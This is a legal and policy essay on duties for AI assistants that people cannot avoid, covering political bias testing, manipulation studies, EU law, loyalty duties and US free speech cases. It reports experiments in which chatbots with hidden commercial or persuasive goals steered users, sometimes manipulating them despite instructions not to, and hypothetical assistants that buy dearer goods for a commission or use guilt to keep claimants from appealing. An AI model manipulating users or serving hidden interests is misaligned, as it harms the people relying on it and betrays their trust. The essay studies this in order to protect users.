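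OpenAI's October 2025 test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The company's GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors on its own scale. Strongly worded liberal prompts pulled answers away from objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred is about politics, almost 1% of political answers could show signs of bias.

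Results also depend on the choice of questions. Meta reported in April 2025 that Llama 4 declined fewer than 2% of prompts on debated topics, while Anthropic's test found that it declined 9%. Both may be correct, since the companies used different prompts and could have counted refusals differently. A regulator should therefore not accept a score from a test that the provider designed. All these figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, which their makers have since replaced, so the tests are more useful as examples of method than as a ranking of current products.

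### What the law could ask of each assistant

A newspaper may support a party because readers can easily buy a different paper. An assistant that people can easily replace should have the same freedom, provided it is open about its slant. The phone assistant should have it too once rival assistants work properly on the phone. Until then, the manufacturer should have to give matching political requests equal help, refuse rarely and evenly across political sides, and publish any standing instruction on political subjects. A regulator should look for patterns across hundreds of paired requests, and act on a single answer only if it contains a clear factual error that the provider refuses to correct. This would make it harder for parties to use complaints for political advantage.

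The benefits assistant needs a stricter rule. If a claimant asks about the planned cut, it should explain what would change, when, and for whom. It should also describe what supporters and opponents say. It should not recommend a position, even if asked, because it speaks for a public office that claimants cannot avoid. But it should not refuse to discuss the plan, because claimants can't prepare for lower payments in April if they don't know about them. If a claimant wants help writing to a member of parliament, the assistant should help equally well whether the letter opposes or supports the cut.

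## Writing a duty not to manipulate

An assistant can treat every seller and political party fairly and still push its user into a bad decision. Suppose a claimant tells the benefits assistant that she is thinking of appealing against a refusal. The contractor earns more when conversations are short, and the assistant remarks that appeals put a great strain on families. The remark may be true and helps no seller or party, but it may lead her to give up money the office owes her.

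A duty not to manipulate would cover this case. Much consumer protection relies on telling people who is trying to influence them and why. Recent experiments suggest that a simple label does little to protect people from a persuasive chatbot, and people who cannot leave the service have few other defences. The law should therefore prohibit unavoidable services from steering people in this way, even if they disclose it.

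### Manipulation, persuasion and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats manipulation as a form of persuasion, which covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to reject them. Manipulation bypasses the person's ability to reason by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness. On this account, deception, which deliberately causes a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

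The benefits assistant could rationally persuade the claimant not to appeal by telling her that one in ten appeals on her grounds succeeds and that a decision takes six months. It would deceive her if it said she had no right to appeal. It would manipulate her without deceiving her if it dwelt on the strain an appeal would put on her children because worried claimants end conversations sooner.

An appeal to emotion is not manipulation if the feeling fits the facts and helps the person decide. For example, someone who has just taken a double dose of medicine ought to be alarmed, and an assistant that kept its tone flat would serve them badly.

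Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it disregards a person's right to think a decision through. It causes outcome harm only if it works and the result is bad for that person. A claimant who ignores the remark about her children and appeals anyway has suffered only process harm, but if the remark leads her to drop an appeal she would have won, she has suffered outcome harm as well.

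If a law requires a bad outcome, an enforcer must prove what the claimant would otherwise have done and whether her appeal would have succeeded. Under a law about the process, the enforcer has to prove only what the assistant did and why. Such a law would also cover small losses that add up. If steering makes people overpay by €2 on each of 50 million purchases, they lose €100 million in total, although no buyer suffers serious harm.

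### When the audience cannot leave

A customer who learns that a salesman earns commission can discount his advice or leave, and the shop knows this. A person who cannot avoid an AI assistant can only discount its advice, and must do so in every conversation. Because that person cannot leave, the provider risks little by continuing to slant the advice.

A company with captive users can have a reason to manipulate them instead of raising its price. Many assistants are free, and a duty to serve may limit what the others can charge. Steering users towards whoever pays the company to do so is then one of the few ways left to profit from their dependence.

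The closest precedent in utility law concerns radios on streetcars. In 1948 Capital Transit, which ran almost all the streetcars and buses in Washington, D.C., agreed to let a radio company put loudspeakers in its vehicles. The programmes were about 90% music, with roughly three minutes of advertising an hour. After passengers protested, the city's Public Utilities Commission held hearings and let the broadcasts continue. It relied partly on a survey in which 76% of passengers favoured the radio and 3% were firmly opposed.

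Two passengers, Pollak and Martin, appealed and won in *Pollak et al. v. Public Utilities Commission of the District of Columbia* (D.C. Circuit, 1951). Judge Edgerton reasoned that most people had to use Capital Transit and therefore had to listen, and that "freedom of attention" is part of the liberty the Constitution protects. He noted that the radio station had advertised a "guaranteed audience", and he quoted a brochure promising advertisers that the volume would rise by about 25% when a commercial came on.

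The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1952, by seven votes to one, in *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak*. Justice Burton wrote that passengers on a public vehicle cannot expect the privacy they have at home. In his view, one objector could not override both the preference of the other passengers and the regulator's considered judgment. He also noted that nobody had made a substantial claim that the company was broadcasting objectionable propaganda. Justice Black accepted the music but thought subjecting passengers to news, speeches or propaganda would violate the First Amendment. Justice Frankfurter took no part, because he felt too strongly about the matter as "a victim of the practice".

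Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that people rode the streetcars out of necessity and that compulsion from circumstances "can be as real as compulsion which comes from a command". Someone at home can turn a programme off and someone in a restaurant can leave, but a passenger can only try not to listen. Douglas feared that the loudspeakers might later carry political programmes. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, courts and scholars have cited the case more than 1,000 times, as often for his dissent as for the majority opinion.

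The majority decided only what the Constitution forbids. It left the company, the public and the commission to decide whether the radios were desirable, so a legislature could still adopt Douglas's reasoning as policy. Burton's main argument is also weaker for AI, because an assistant can stop steering one user without affecting anyone else, while a bus cannot play the radio for only some passengers.

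Still, older utility law offers little guidance on manipulation. Capital Transit's passengers knew when they were hearing an advertisement, everyone on board heard the same one, and the loudspeaker could not adapt its message to what a passenger had just said. The other carrier and utility cases described earlier concern refusals, prices and care. *Pollak* helps to explain why a captive audience deserves more protection, but the drafter needs other sources to define manipulation and establish how well it works.

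### An experiment with a persuasive bookseller

The clearest evidence on shopping comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book, which they expected to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better on average than the others.

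After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
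| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format by itself made little difference. Choices of sponsored books rose sharply when the researchers told the model to promote those books, and the increase was similar for all five models. Outright false claims were rare. Far more often, the model tailored its praise of a sponsored book to the reader, attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model had talked down the alternatives. This does not prove that the tactics caused the choice, because the models generated them without the researchers assigning them.

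The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant, but the published standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a very small rise. The labelled version also ran about three weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Labels may therefore help somewhat. But more than half of the people who had received a warning and could see the labels still chose a sponsored book, which is too many for a law to rely on labels alone.

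The experiment covered one session and one kind of product. It can't show that any company gives its assistant such instructions, or that people would behave the same way when spending their own money on something expensive. It is strong evidence of influence, but weak evidence that the participants ended up worse off. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, about a third kept the book, and the rate did not differ significantly between the groups. After learning which books had sponsors, around 5% of those who had met a persuasive chatbot changed from keeping the book to taking the dollar. Most people seem to have been content with a book that someone else had picked for commercial reasons.

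### DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on more serious subjects in nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject. A third of them read cards with one-sided arguments. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour a riskier investment fund. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive or invent facts.

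The researchers then asked for commitments. Participants could sign a petition or give part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake money on the fund they had chosen, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. Participants learned at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

The model had its strongest effects in finance, where both versions changed more opinions than the cards did and persuaded more people to stake their bonus. On public policy, both versions changed more opinions and won more signatures than the cards, but not significantly more donations. The effects were weakest in health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on almost every measure, so a test in one country does not reliably predict results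 in another.

In the policy conversations, the researchers used another AI model to look for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency. They found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. At the lower rate, if manipulative replies occurred at random, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The true share is probably smaller, because manipulative replies tend to cluster in the same conversations.

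More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. The two versions of the model usually changed opinions about equally often, and people exposed to appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's goal. A law that only listed forbidden tactics would therefore miss much of the influence. The hidden goal itself appears to be a better target, since a model with such a goal sometimes manipulated people even though its instructions forbade deception (the 8.8% figure).

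These studies cannot show how much of the effect came from manipulation. Reading cards differs from a conversation in many ways, and the researchers counted every change of opinion, including those that followed from good arguments. For ethical reasons, they also could not expose anyone to a real loss. They tested one model from their own company, and newer models may be more persuasive or more reluctant to manipulate.

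### Explaining the tactic as it happens

A fuller warning may work better than a label. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pushing them towards a harmful belief. About half of them saw manipulative replies flagged after the third exchange, and could open a flagged reply to see which words were manipulative, how the tactic worked and what hidden goal it might serve. People with these explanations moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those without them.

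This result is compatible with the book experiment, because the two measured different things. It suggests that people can resist manipulation if they learn about it in detail and at the right moment. But Smith and colleagues took the explanations from the chatbot's own plan. When they tried instead to identify the tactics from the conversation text, an AI classifier hardly agreed with the human judges, who agreed only moderately with one another.

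A provider could give such explanations, since it writes the assistant's instructions. But a provider that knows its assistant is manipulating users should stop the manipulation instead of explaining it to them. The technique is more promising for an independent tool, if someone can make one that works from the conversation alone.

The low detection rates also weaken the threat that customers will leave. In the earlier example of a free assistant, sponsored suggestions that raised revenue per user by a tenth were profitable if fewer than 9.1% of users left. In the book experiment, 22.3% of people who used the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. At that rate, about two in five of those who noticed would have to leave before the provider lost money. When the chatbot hid its intentions, only 14.6% noticed, so more than three in five of them would have to leave, and hardly any will where leaving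 is impractical.

### The EU ban, element by element

The EU's AI Act already prohibits some manipulation. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treats the technique, the distortion of behaviour and the harm as separate components of the prohibition, and the Act's wording adds two more conditions. Suppose the phone assistant uses the bookseller's tactics to sell headphones from the manufacturer's shop, and each buyer overpays by €25.

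| Element | What the law requires | The headphones |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | Met |
| Technique | It is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Met if the manufacturer ordered it, arguable if the model learned it unprompted |
| Distortion | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by impairing an informed decision | Probably met if buyers never hear of a cheaper offer |
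| Changed decision | People decide something they otherwise would not have | Met for those who would have bought the cheaper pair |
| Harm | The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be | Probably not met |

The original proposal was narrower, covering only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts that the European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The final text also protects groups as well as individuals, and covers harmful effects that nobody intended. Covering unintended effects suits AI models, since a model can learn to manipulate people during training without anyone intending it. But the text also contains the word "purposefully", which a provider could use to argue that the ban excludes such behavior.

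The requirement of significant harm is the main reason the ban would miss the headphones. It also means that the Act allows some manipulative techniques. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists systems that use subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking among the examples that fall outside the ban. Personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative if it complies with the Act and with data protection and consumer law. The harm threshold is too high for a service that people cannot avoid, though a high threshold is reasonable for a ban that covers every AI system and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (eucrim, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

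The benefits assistant is more likely to break this law. A neighbouring ban protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation, which would include many claimants. This ban also requires significant harm, but losing €800 a month in housing benefit would surely qualify.

The Digital Services Act prohibits manipulative interface design whether or not it causes significant harm, but the ban applies only to online platforms, so it does not cover ChatGPT as a designated search engine.

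### Loyalty and information fiduciaries

Some scholars would go further and require AI agents to be loyal. Riedl and Desai (2025), *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it for $450 from another seller because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed its instructions and told no lies, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty in agency law, the law on people who act for others. That duty requires agents to act for the benefit of the person they represent, called the principal, and forbids them from using their position to make a private profit.

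Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Riedl and Desai argue that these aims do not include loyalty. An assistant could meet all three, at least as developers usually understand them, and still buy at $450.

Agency law fits software badly in other respects. The relationship begins when the agent agrees to act under the principal's control, and the law relies on penalties that a program does not feel. Kolt (2025), *Governing AI Agents*, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work less well on agents whose decisions are very fast and hard to interpret. For such reasons, Desai and Riedl (2026), *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, advise against applying agency law directly. They treat it as a specification of harms that engineers can design against. A statute can also put the duty on the company, which does respond to penalties.

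Consent is a more serious problem. Agency law generally lets a principal accept an agent's conflict of interest after full disclosure. A phone company would put that disclosure in its terms of service, and a phone owner with no workable alternative would have to agree. Consent should therefore not be enough to permit a conflict of interest when the service is practically unavoidable.

Loyalty suits some tasks better than others. When the phone assistant buys headphones, there is no good reason for it to serve anyone but the buyer. The benefits assistant must help claimants, but it must also apply the rules and refuse to help with false claims. So it cannot put one claimant's interest above everything else, though it can avoid manipulating any of them.

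Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a broader model in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that online companies resemble fiduciaries such as doctors and lawyers because users depend on them, reveal a great deal to them and cannot see how they use that information. He would demand less of these companies than of a doctor. The companies could still sell advertising, but could not invite people's trust and then use their information against them.

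Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that directors of American companies already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and that a firm that depends on targeted advertising makes money from practices that harm its users, whereas doctors' interests conflict far less with those of their patients. They also feared that the proposal would leave the dominant companies' size and business models intact and draw attention away from stronger remedies.

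Balkin replied that directors' duties to shareholders do not entitle a company to break the law, so a statutory duty to users would come first. He also saw no reason a government could not enforce competition law alongside that duty. Andrew Tuch, another legal scholar, noted that in finance, companies with shareholders already act as fiduciaries for their clients.

These replies answer the objection about shareholders well. They are less convincing about advertising, because a duty of loyalty would either prohibit much of what such companies do or be too weak to change it. Khan and Pozen prefer structural remedies, but as noted earlier, competition does not help people who have only one assistant available. It is better to adopt specific prohibitions from the fiduciary model without calling the companies fiduciaries, which avoids the question of whether a phone company is like a doctor.

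### What companies promise about advertising

Several companies already have rules on advertising in their assistants. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compiles the official positions as of May 2026, which may have changed since.

| Service | Where commercial content appears | What the company says |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, on the Free and Go plans | Labelled advertisements do not influence answers |
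| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | A short introduction explains the link to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and in some markets inside the overview | Google's existing auctions select the advertisements |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed in chats | Meta may use chats to personalise advertising on its other services |
| Perplexity | Product cards that allow direct purchase | Sellers cannot pay to appear among related products |
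| Claude | None | No sponsored links, advertiser influence or unsolicited product placement |

If the companies keep these promises, most of these services are much less manipulative than the persuasive bookseller. Claude's rule is the strictest, but any company can drop a voluntary rule when it needs money.

The rules also deal mainly with the most visible kind of influence. Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels: naming a product, framing the information around it, redirecting what the user does next, and shaping what the user wants over time. Labels and separate boxes address the first. The bookseller mostly used the second, praising some books warmly and others only faintly. Qiu and Mei measure influence at any level by comparing how likely a product is to be recommended or chosen with and without the commercial instruction. By that measure, the instruction to persuade added 34.4 percentage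 points in the book experiment, an increase from 26.8% to 61.2%.

An advertisement can exploit a person's weakness even when it appears outside the assistant's answer. OpenAI selects advertisements mainly by their relevance to the context and intent of the conversation, and Copilot selects them using the whole conversation. A man who tells his assistant that he can't pay his rent might see an advertisement for an expensive loan below the answer. Even if the advertisement is accurately labelled and the answer is impartial, the timing takes advantage of his distress. A duty not to manipulate should therefore cover how a provider chooses advertisements as well as what the assistant writes.

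### A draft duty and the phone assistant

A duty for practically unavoidable services might read:

1. The provider must not train or instruct the assistant to steer users' decisions in the interest of the provider or anyone who pays it.
2. The assistant must not use false urgency, guilt or exaggerated fear to influence a user, or exploit a weakness such as tiredness, debt or loneliness. The provider must observe the same limits when it chooses which advertisements to show and when.
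3. When the assistant buys, books or files something for a user, it must choose the option that best meets the user's instructions, and must not conceal a better one that it has found.
4. Neither a notice nor the user's consent excuses a breach.
5. A breach does not require proof that the user changed a decision or lost money. Where nobody intended the conduct, the provider is liable only for a pattern that reasonable testing would have revealed.

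On the hypothetical phone, paragraph 2 would prohibit the assistant from saving its offers for late at night, when an owner buys impulsively, even if every offer is true and the owner buys nothing. The assistant would break paragraph 3 if it found the same headphones at €425 and €450 and ordered the €450 pair because that seller pays commission.

When an owner asks to cancel a food delivery subscription, the assistant should say once what the owner would lose, such as a discount that ends this month. It should not add that the driver depends on regular customers. Even if that is true, saying it uses guilt to protect the manufacturer's stake in the delivery firm.

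The duty still permits much persuasion. If another shop's charger lacks a safety certificate, the assistant should say so, even though the warning helps the manufacturer sell its own charger. Owners may also want the assistant to pressure them. Someone who asks it to nag them about going to the gym has chosen the goal themselves, so paragraph 2 should include an exception for such requests, as long as the user can withdraw them at any time.

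A single answer will rarely prove that the assistant is steering people. The assistant might describe the manufacturer's kettle in 90 words and a rival's in 23 because the first has more features. If the same gap appears across thousands of products, the manufacturer should have to explain it. Paragraph 5 protects a provider from liability for one odd sentence that nobody could have predicted, but not for a pattern the provider never checked for.

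These rules would reduce the manufacturer's income, so it might charge more for the phone. That is better for buyers, because they can compare the prices of phones before choosing one but cannot easily see what hidden steering costs them afterwards.

Once rival assistants work properly on the phone, the manufacturer could have more freedom under paragraph 1. It could offer an assistant that promotes its own products, provided it disclosed this to owners prominently and not just in the terms of service. Owners who disliked this could switch. Paragraphs 2 and 3 should still apply, because owners will not switch to escape a harm they have not noticed.

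## Which body can impose the duties, and the limits set by free speech

A court could find these duties in the common law, a legislature could enact them, an existing agency could adopt them under a statute it already enforces, or a public office could write them into a contract with the AI provider. In the United States, only a legislature can realistically impose the full set on the phone assistant, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what it can make the assistant say. The benefits office can impose most of them by contract, with far less constitutional difficulty. European legislators have more freedom to impose such duties and have already done so.

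### The Ohio ruling on Google Search

In June 2021 Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a state court to declare Google Search a common carrier and a public utility. His office objected to Google's ability to put its own products ahead of its competitors'. No Ohio statute imposed the duties of either on search engines, so the state relied on law made by judges. A trial judge dismissed the case in August 2025, and three judges of the Ohio Court of Appeals unanimously agreed in *State ex rel. Yost v. Google* (June 2026).

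According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules*, Ohio's test requires a common carrier to transport passengers or other people's property for payment and to hold itself out as willing to serve the whole public without distinction.

Search results failed the first part because Google creates what it delivers. A telephone company passes on the caller's words as it receives them, whereas Google searches its own index for matches to a query, ranks and filters what it finds, and assembles a new page. The court was willing to assume that Google might owe some duty in transmitting the query, but Ohio was complaining about the results.

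On the second part, the court reasoned that regulators and judges had traditionally enforced a carrier's duty of equal treatment by reviewing its rates. Google's users pay nothing, so there is no rate to review. A judge would have to regulate the content and order of the results instead, and the common law has no model for that.

The reasoning on the first part is strong, and it applies even more clearly to an AI assistant that writes its own answers. It applies less well when an assistant carries out an instruction. If a phone owner tells the assistant to send a message or order a taxi from a named firm, it passes the owner's message or request to someone else, much as a telegraph company did.

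The reasoning on the second part is weaker. Google answers queries from almost anyone, and whether a business offers to serve everyone does not depend on how easily a court could supervise it. The innkeeper in *Rex v. Ivens* was liable for turning a traveller away, and the judge did not need to examine the price of the room. So although the absence of a price is a good reason for judges not to supervise rankings, it is a poor reason to reject a claim by someone a provider has locked out.

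Ohio also argued that the principle in *Munn v. Illinois* applied because Google had become so central to modern life. The court replied that *Munn* had upheld a law passed by a legislature and did not authorise judges to impose such duties themselves. The Open Markets Institute's *Amicus Brief Urges Ohio Court of Appeals to Uphold State’s Authority* (2025) had cited more than three centuries in which courts as well as legislatures imposed them. Courts did impose such duties, but on businesses that carried, stored or lodged something. In Ohio, then, evidence that people cannot avoid a service will not make the provider a common carrier, though it may persuade a legislature to act.

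The judges said worries about Google's influence might justify narrowly drawn legislation on transparency or demonstrable harms. They also warned that treating rankings as common carriage would raise a First Amendment problem. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)* (2026), reads this warning as a reason for legislatures not to act either. He is probably right about laws that dictate rankings, but his reading is too broad because it also covers the two kinds of legislation the court suggested.

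The court thought federal communications law might also override a state ruling, because that law treats search engines as "information services", which are exempt from common carrier rules. This is doubtful, because in 2022 a federal appeals court let California enforce its own broadband rules even though the federal regulator also classified broadband as an information service at the time.

The ruling does not bind other states, but its reasoning extends beyond search. Bloomberg Law's *Ohio's Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026) reported that the presiding judge wondered at the April hearing whether a win for Ohio would also open ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Daily Case Announcements Archive* (2026) lists no Google case accepted for review by 29 October, though it might omit pending or refused requests. Yost has since left office,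 and Goldman doubts that the state will keep litigating.

In April 2026 Ohio's highest court held that a company that arranged with landlords to sell electricity to their tenants was a public utility. Like benefits claimants, the tenants had a supplier that somebody else had picked. But the court could rely on a statute that defined public utilities and put a commission in charge of them, and Ohio has no such statute for AI.

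### What happened to federal net neutrality

An agency may be able to impose duties under an old statute sooner than a legislature could pass a new law, but the agency's rules may not last. The FCC, the federal communications regulator, adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and adopted them again in 2024. These rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites or charging them for priority.

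The FCC's rules depended on how the Communications Act classifies broadband. The Act imposes common carrier duties on a "telecommunications service", which transmits information the user has chosen without changing it, but not on an "information service", which lets people generate, store, process or retrieve information. On 2 January 2025 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that broadband providers offer only an information service, so the FCC had no authority for its rules.

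The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) links the Sixth Circuit's decision to strike down the FCC's net neutrality rules to *Loper Bright*, a 2024 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) says that, as a result, the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts.

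The Sixth Circuit interpreted a statute, not the Constitution, so Congress could still enact net neutrality. But the decision makes it unlikely that the Communications Act could be read to cover AI. A broadband company mostly moves its customers' data unaltered, yet the court held that it provides an "information service", which is exempt from common-carrier duties. A chatbot generates and processes information, which is close to the Act's definition of that term. A duty that an agency can repeal also may not last, as the FCC showed by changing course three times in nine years.

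Agencies whose statutes are already broad are in a better position. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, and its proposed statement on political steering relies on that power. State attorneys general enforce similar laws. These powers could apply to an assistant that lies about a sponsor, but they do not give anyone a general right to service.

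### Conditions in a public contract

The benefits office can require the contractor to accept every applicant, review suspensions before they take effect, and refer claimants to charities by published criteria. It can do so without waiting for a legislature or for a decision on whether the contractor is a utility.

Free speech is only a small obstacle here, because the assistant speaks for the office and a government may decide what its own services tell the public. A contractor that wanted to give claimants different advice would have a weak constitutional argument for doing so.

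The benefits office can impose duties only on what it buys. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring health groups that received federal money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the funded programme into the groups' own beliefs. Similarly, the office could not use its contract to change how a chatbot that the contractor sells to the public answers political questions.

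Contracts also expire, and claimants are not parties to them. If the office wants short conversations as much as the contractor does, there may be nobody to insist on the terms. A statute should therefore require public bodies to include the duties in every such contract and let claimants rely on those duties.

### What *Moody* decided

For a privately chosen assistant, the main constitutional authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove, rank or label users' posts. Two trade associations challenged the laws as a whole. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts because those courts had concentrated on the main feeds and had not considered what else the laws might cover, such as direct messages.

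A majority then explained that a platform creates an expressive product when it selects and ranks other people's posts under its own standards, and that the First Amendment generally bars a state from forcing it to include messages it would prefer to leave out. The platform keeps this protection even if it excludes only a few posts. Texas was therefore unlikely to succeed in applying its law to Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage.

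Texas passed its law to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms. The majority held that this was not a valid interest, even under the more lenient of the two tests that might apply. A law that required private chatbots to be politically balanced in order to improve public debate would face the same objection.

Calling an assistant a utility would not avoid the free speech problem. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1986), one of the precedents the Court relied on, California had tried to make a utility include a consumer group's material in its mailings to customers. The Court held that the company had a right not to carry speech it disagreed with, even though its customers could hardly choose another supplier.

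Lack of choice can still matter. In *Turner Broadcasting* (1994), the Court considered a federal law that made cable companies carry local television stations, and noted that a cable company controls the pathway into its subscribers' homes and can shut out other speakers. Three years later it upheld the law by five votes to four, accepting that Congress wanted to preserve free local television and fair competition, not to promote any viewpoint. This is the best American precedent for basing a speech-related duty on unavoidability, but it is not a close match, because a cable company passes on whole programmes and an assistant usually writes something new.

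*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online*, from the privacy group EPIC, reads *Moody* as leaving room for laws that promote competition or give users more control over what they see. That reading is consistent with *Turner* and supports measures such as letting rival assistants use the wake word.

### Is an AI system's output protected speech?

*Moody* did not decide how the First Amendment applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without any content standards. In a concurrence quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Barrett wrote that people who decide to remove certain posts keep their First Amendment protection when they use an algorithm to do it. She thought the answer might differ for an algorithm that just shows users whatever it predicts they will like. Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch asked whether decisions that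 even an AI system's programmers do not understand are as expressive as human ones.

State courts have used this gap. Zhao's *TikTok After Moody*, a student note from Harvard Law School, counts at least ten attorneys general who have defeated TikTok's motions to dismiss their cases, most recently in Massachusetts in May 2026. A New York judge reasoned that the videos TikTok recommends may reflect the user's editorial choices rather than the company's. Other courts relied on features such as endless scrolling, which allegedly cause harm whatever the videos contain. At this stage the judges had to assume the states' allegations were true, so a trial could still show that TikTok ranks videos partly by their content.

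Zhao proposes asking whether a system ranks items by their own features or only by how people have interacted with them. He argues that a system that ignores the features conveys no human preference about content. Jack Balkin objects that the people who chose to maximise engagement were pursuing a human goal. Zhao replies that if relevance to the user counted as a message, almost any sorting method would be protected speech. The reply is reasonable, but few systems may qualify for his exception, because Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, legal scholars he cites, think hardly any algorithms lack content standards.

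AI assistants do not fit the exception well. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to follow published standards, including rules on contested politics. These standards resemble the community guidelines that mattered in *Moody*. A developer that can trace an answer to one of its own rules has good evidence that it made an editorial choice. Its claim to have made one is weaker when the answer reflects a tendency nobody chose, such as the preference for famous skincare brands described earlier.

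Few courts have ruled directly on chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over the death of her son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. A federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words produced by a language model should count as speech. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the case. The August 2026 decision in favour of Anthropic protected the company's public criticism of the Pentagon, not Claude's answers.

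The case against First Amendment protection for AI answers is that nobody intends any particular sentence a model writes, and a program has no views to express. The best reply is that the First Amendment also protects listeners. If AI answers were not speech, a government could forbid assistants to criticise it, and their users would not hear that criticism. Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, in *Barrett’s Moody Concurrence*, defends full protection for algorithms and AI. The Cato Institute's *Ohio v. Google* compares Google's control of its results to a newspaper's choice of opinion articles. The comparison is less convincing for an assistant that people cannot replace, because its users have an interest in hearing what it leaves out.

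Courts will probably give AI answers substantial free speech protection, and a drafter should plan for that. But a company that calls an answer its own expression will find it harder to use Section 230, the American liability shield, which covers only information that others provide. According to the Ohio Standard's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*, a Munich court held in June 2026 that Google can be directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. Google said it would appeal.

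### Access, content and fraud

A duty to serve mainly regulates access. It requires the provider to accept a person and give them what it gives everyone else, but lets the provider decide what its assistant says. The Congressional Research Service notes a helpful precedent, in which the U.S. Supreme Court let a state require a shopping centre to admit students handing out pamphlets and collecting signatures. The draft clause lets a provider apply reasonable published limits to every user, which is a good answer to a provider that might object to its system writing for people it despises.

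Statutes about who may hold an account can survive in court. Law360's *Split 6th Circ. Revives Ohio's Social Media Age Limit Law* reported in June 2026 that a divided appeals court had upheld an Ohio law requiring parental consent before children under 16 open social media accounts. The ruling supports a duty to serve only indirectly, because the Ohio law restricts who can open an account.

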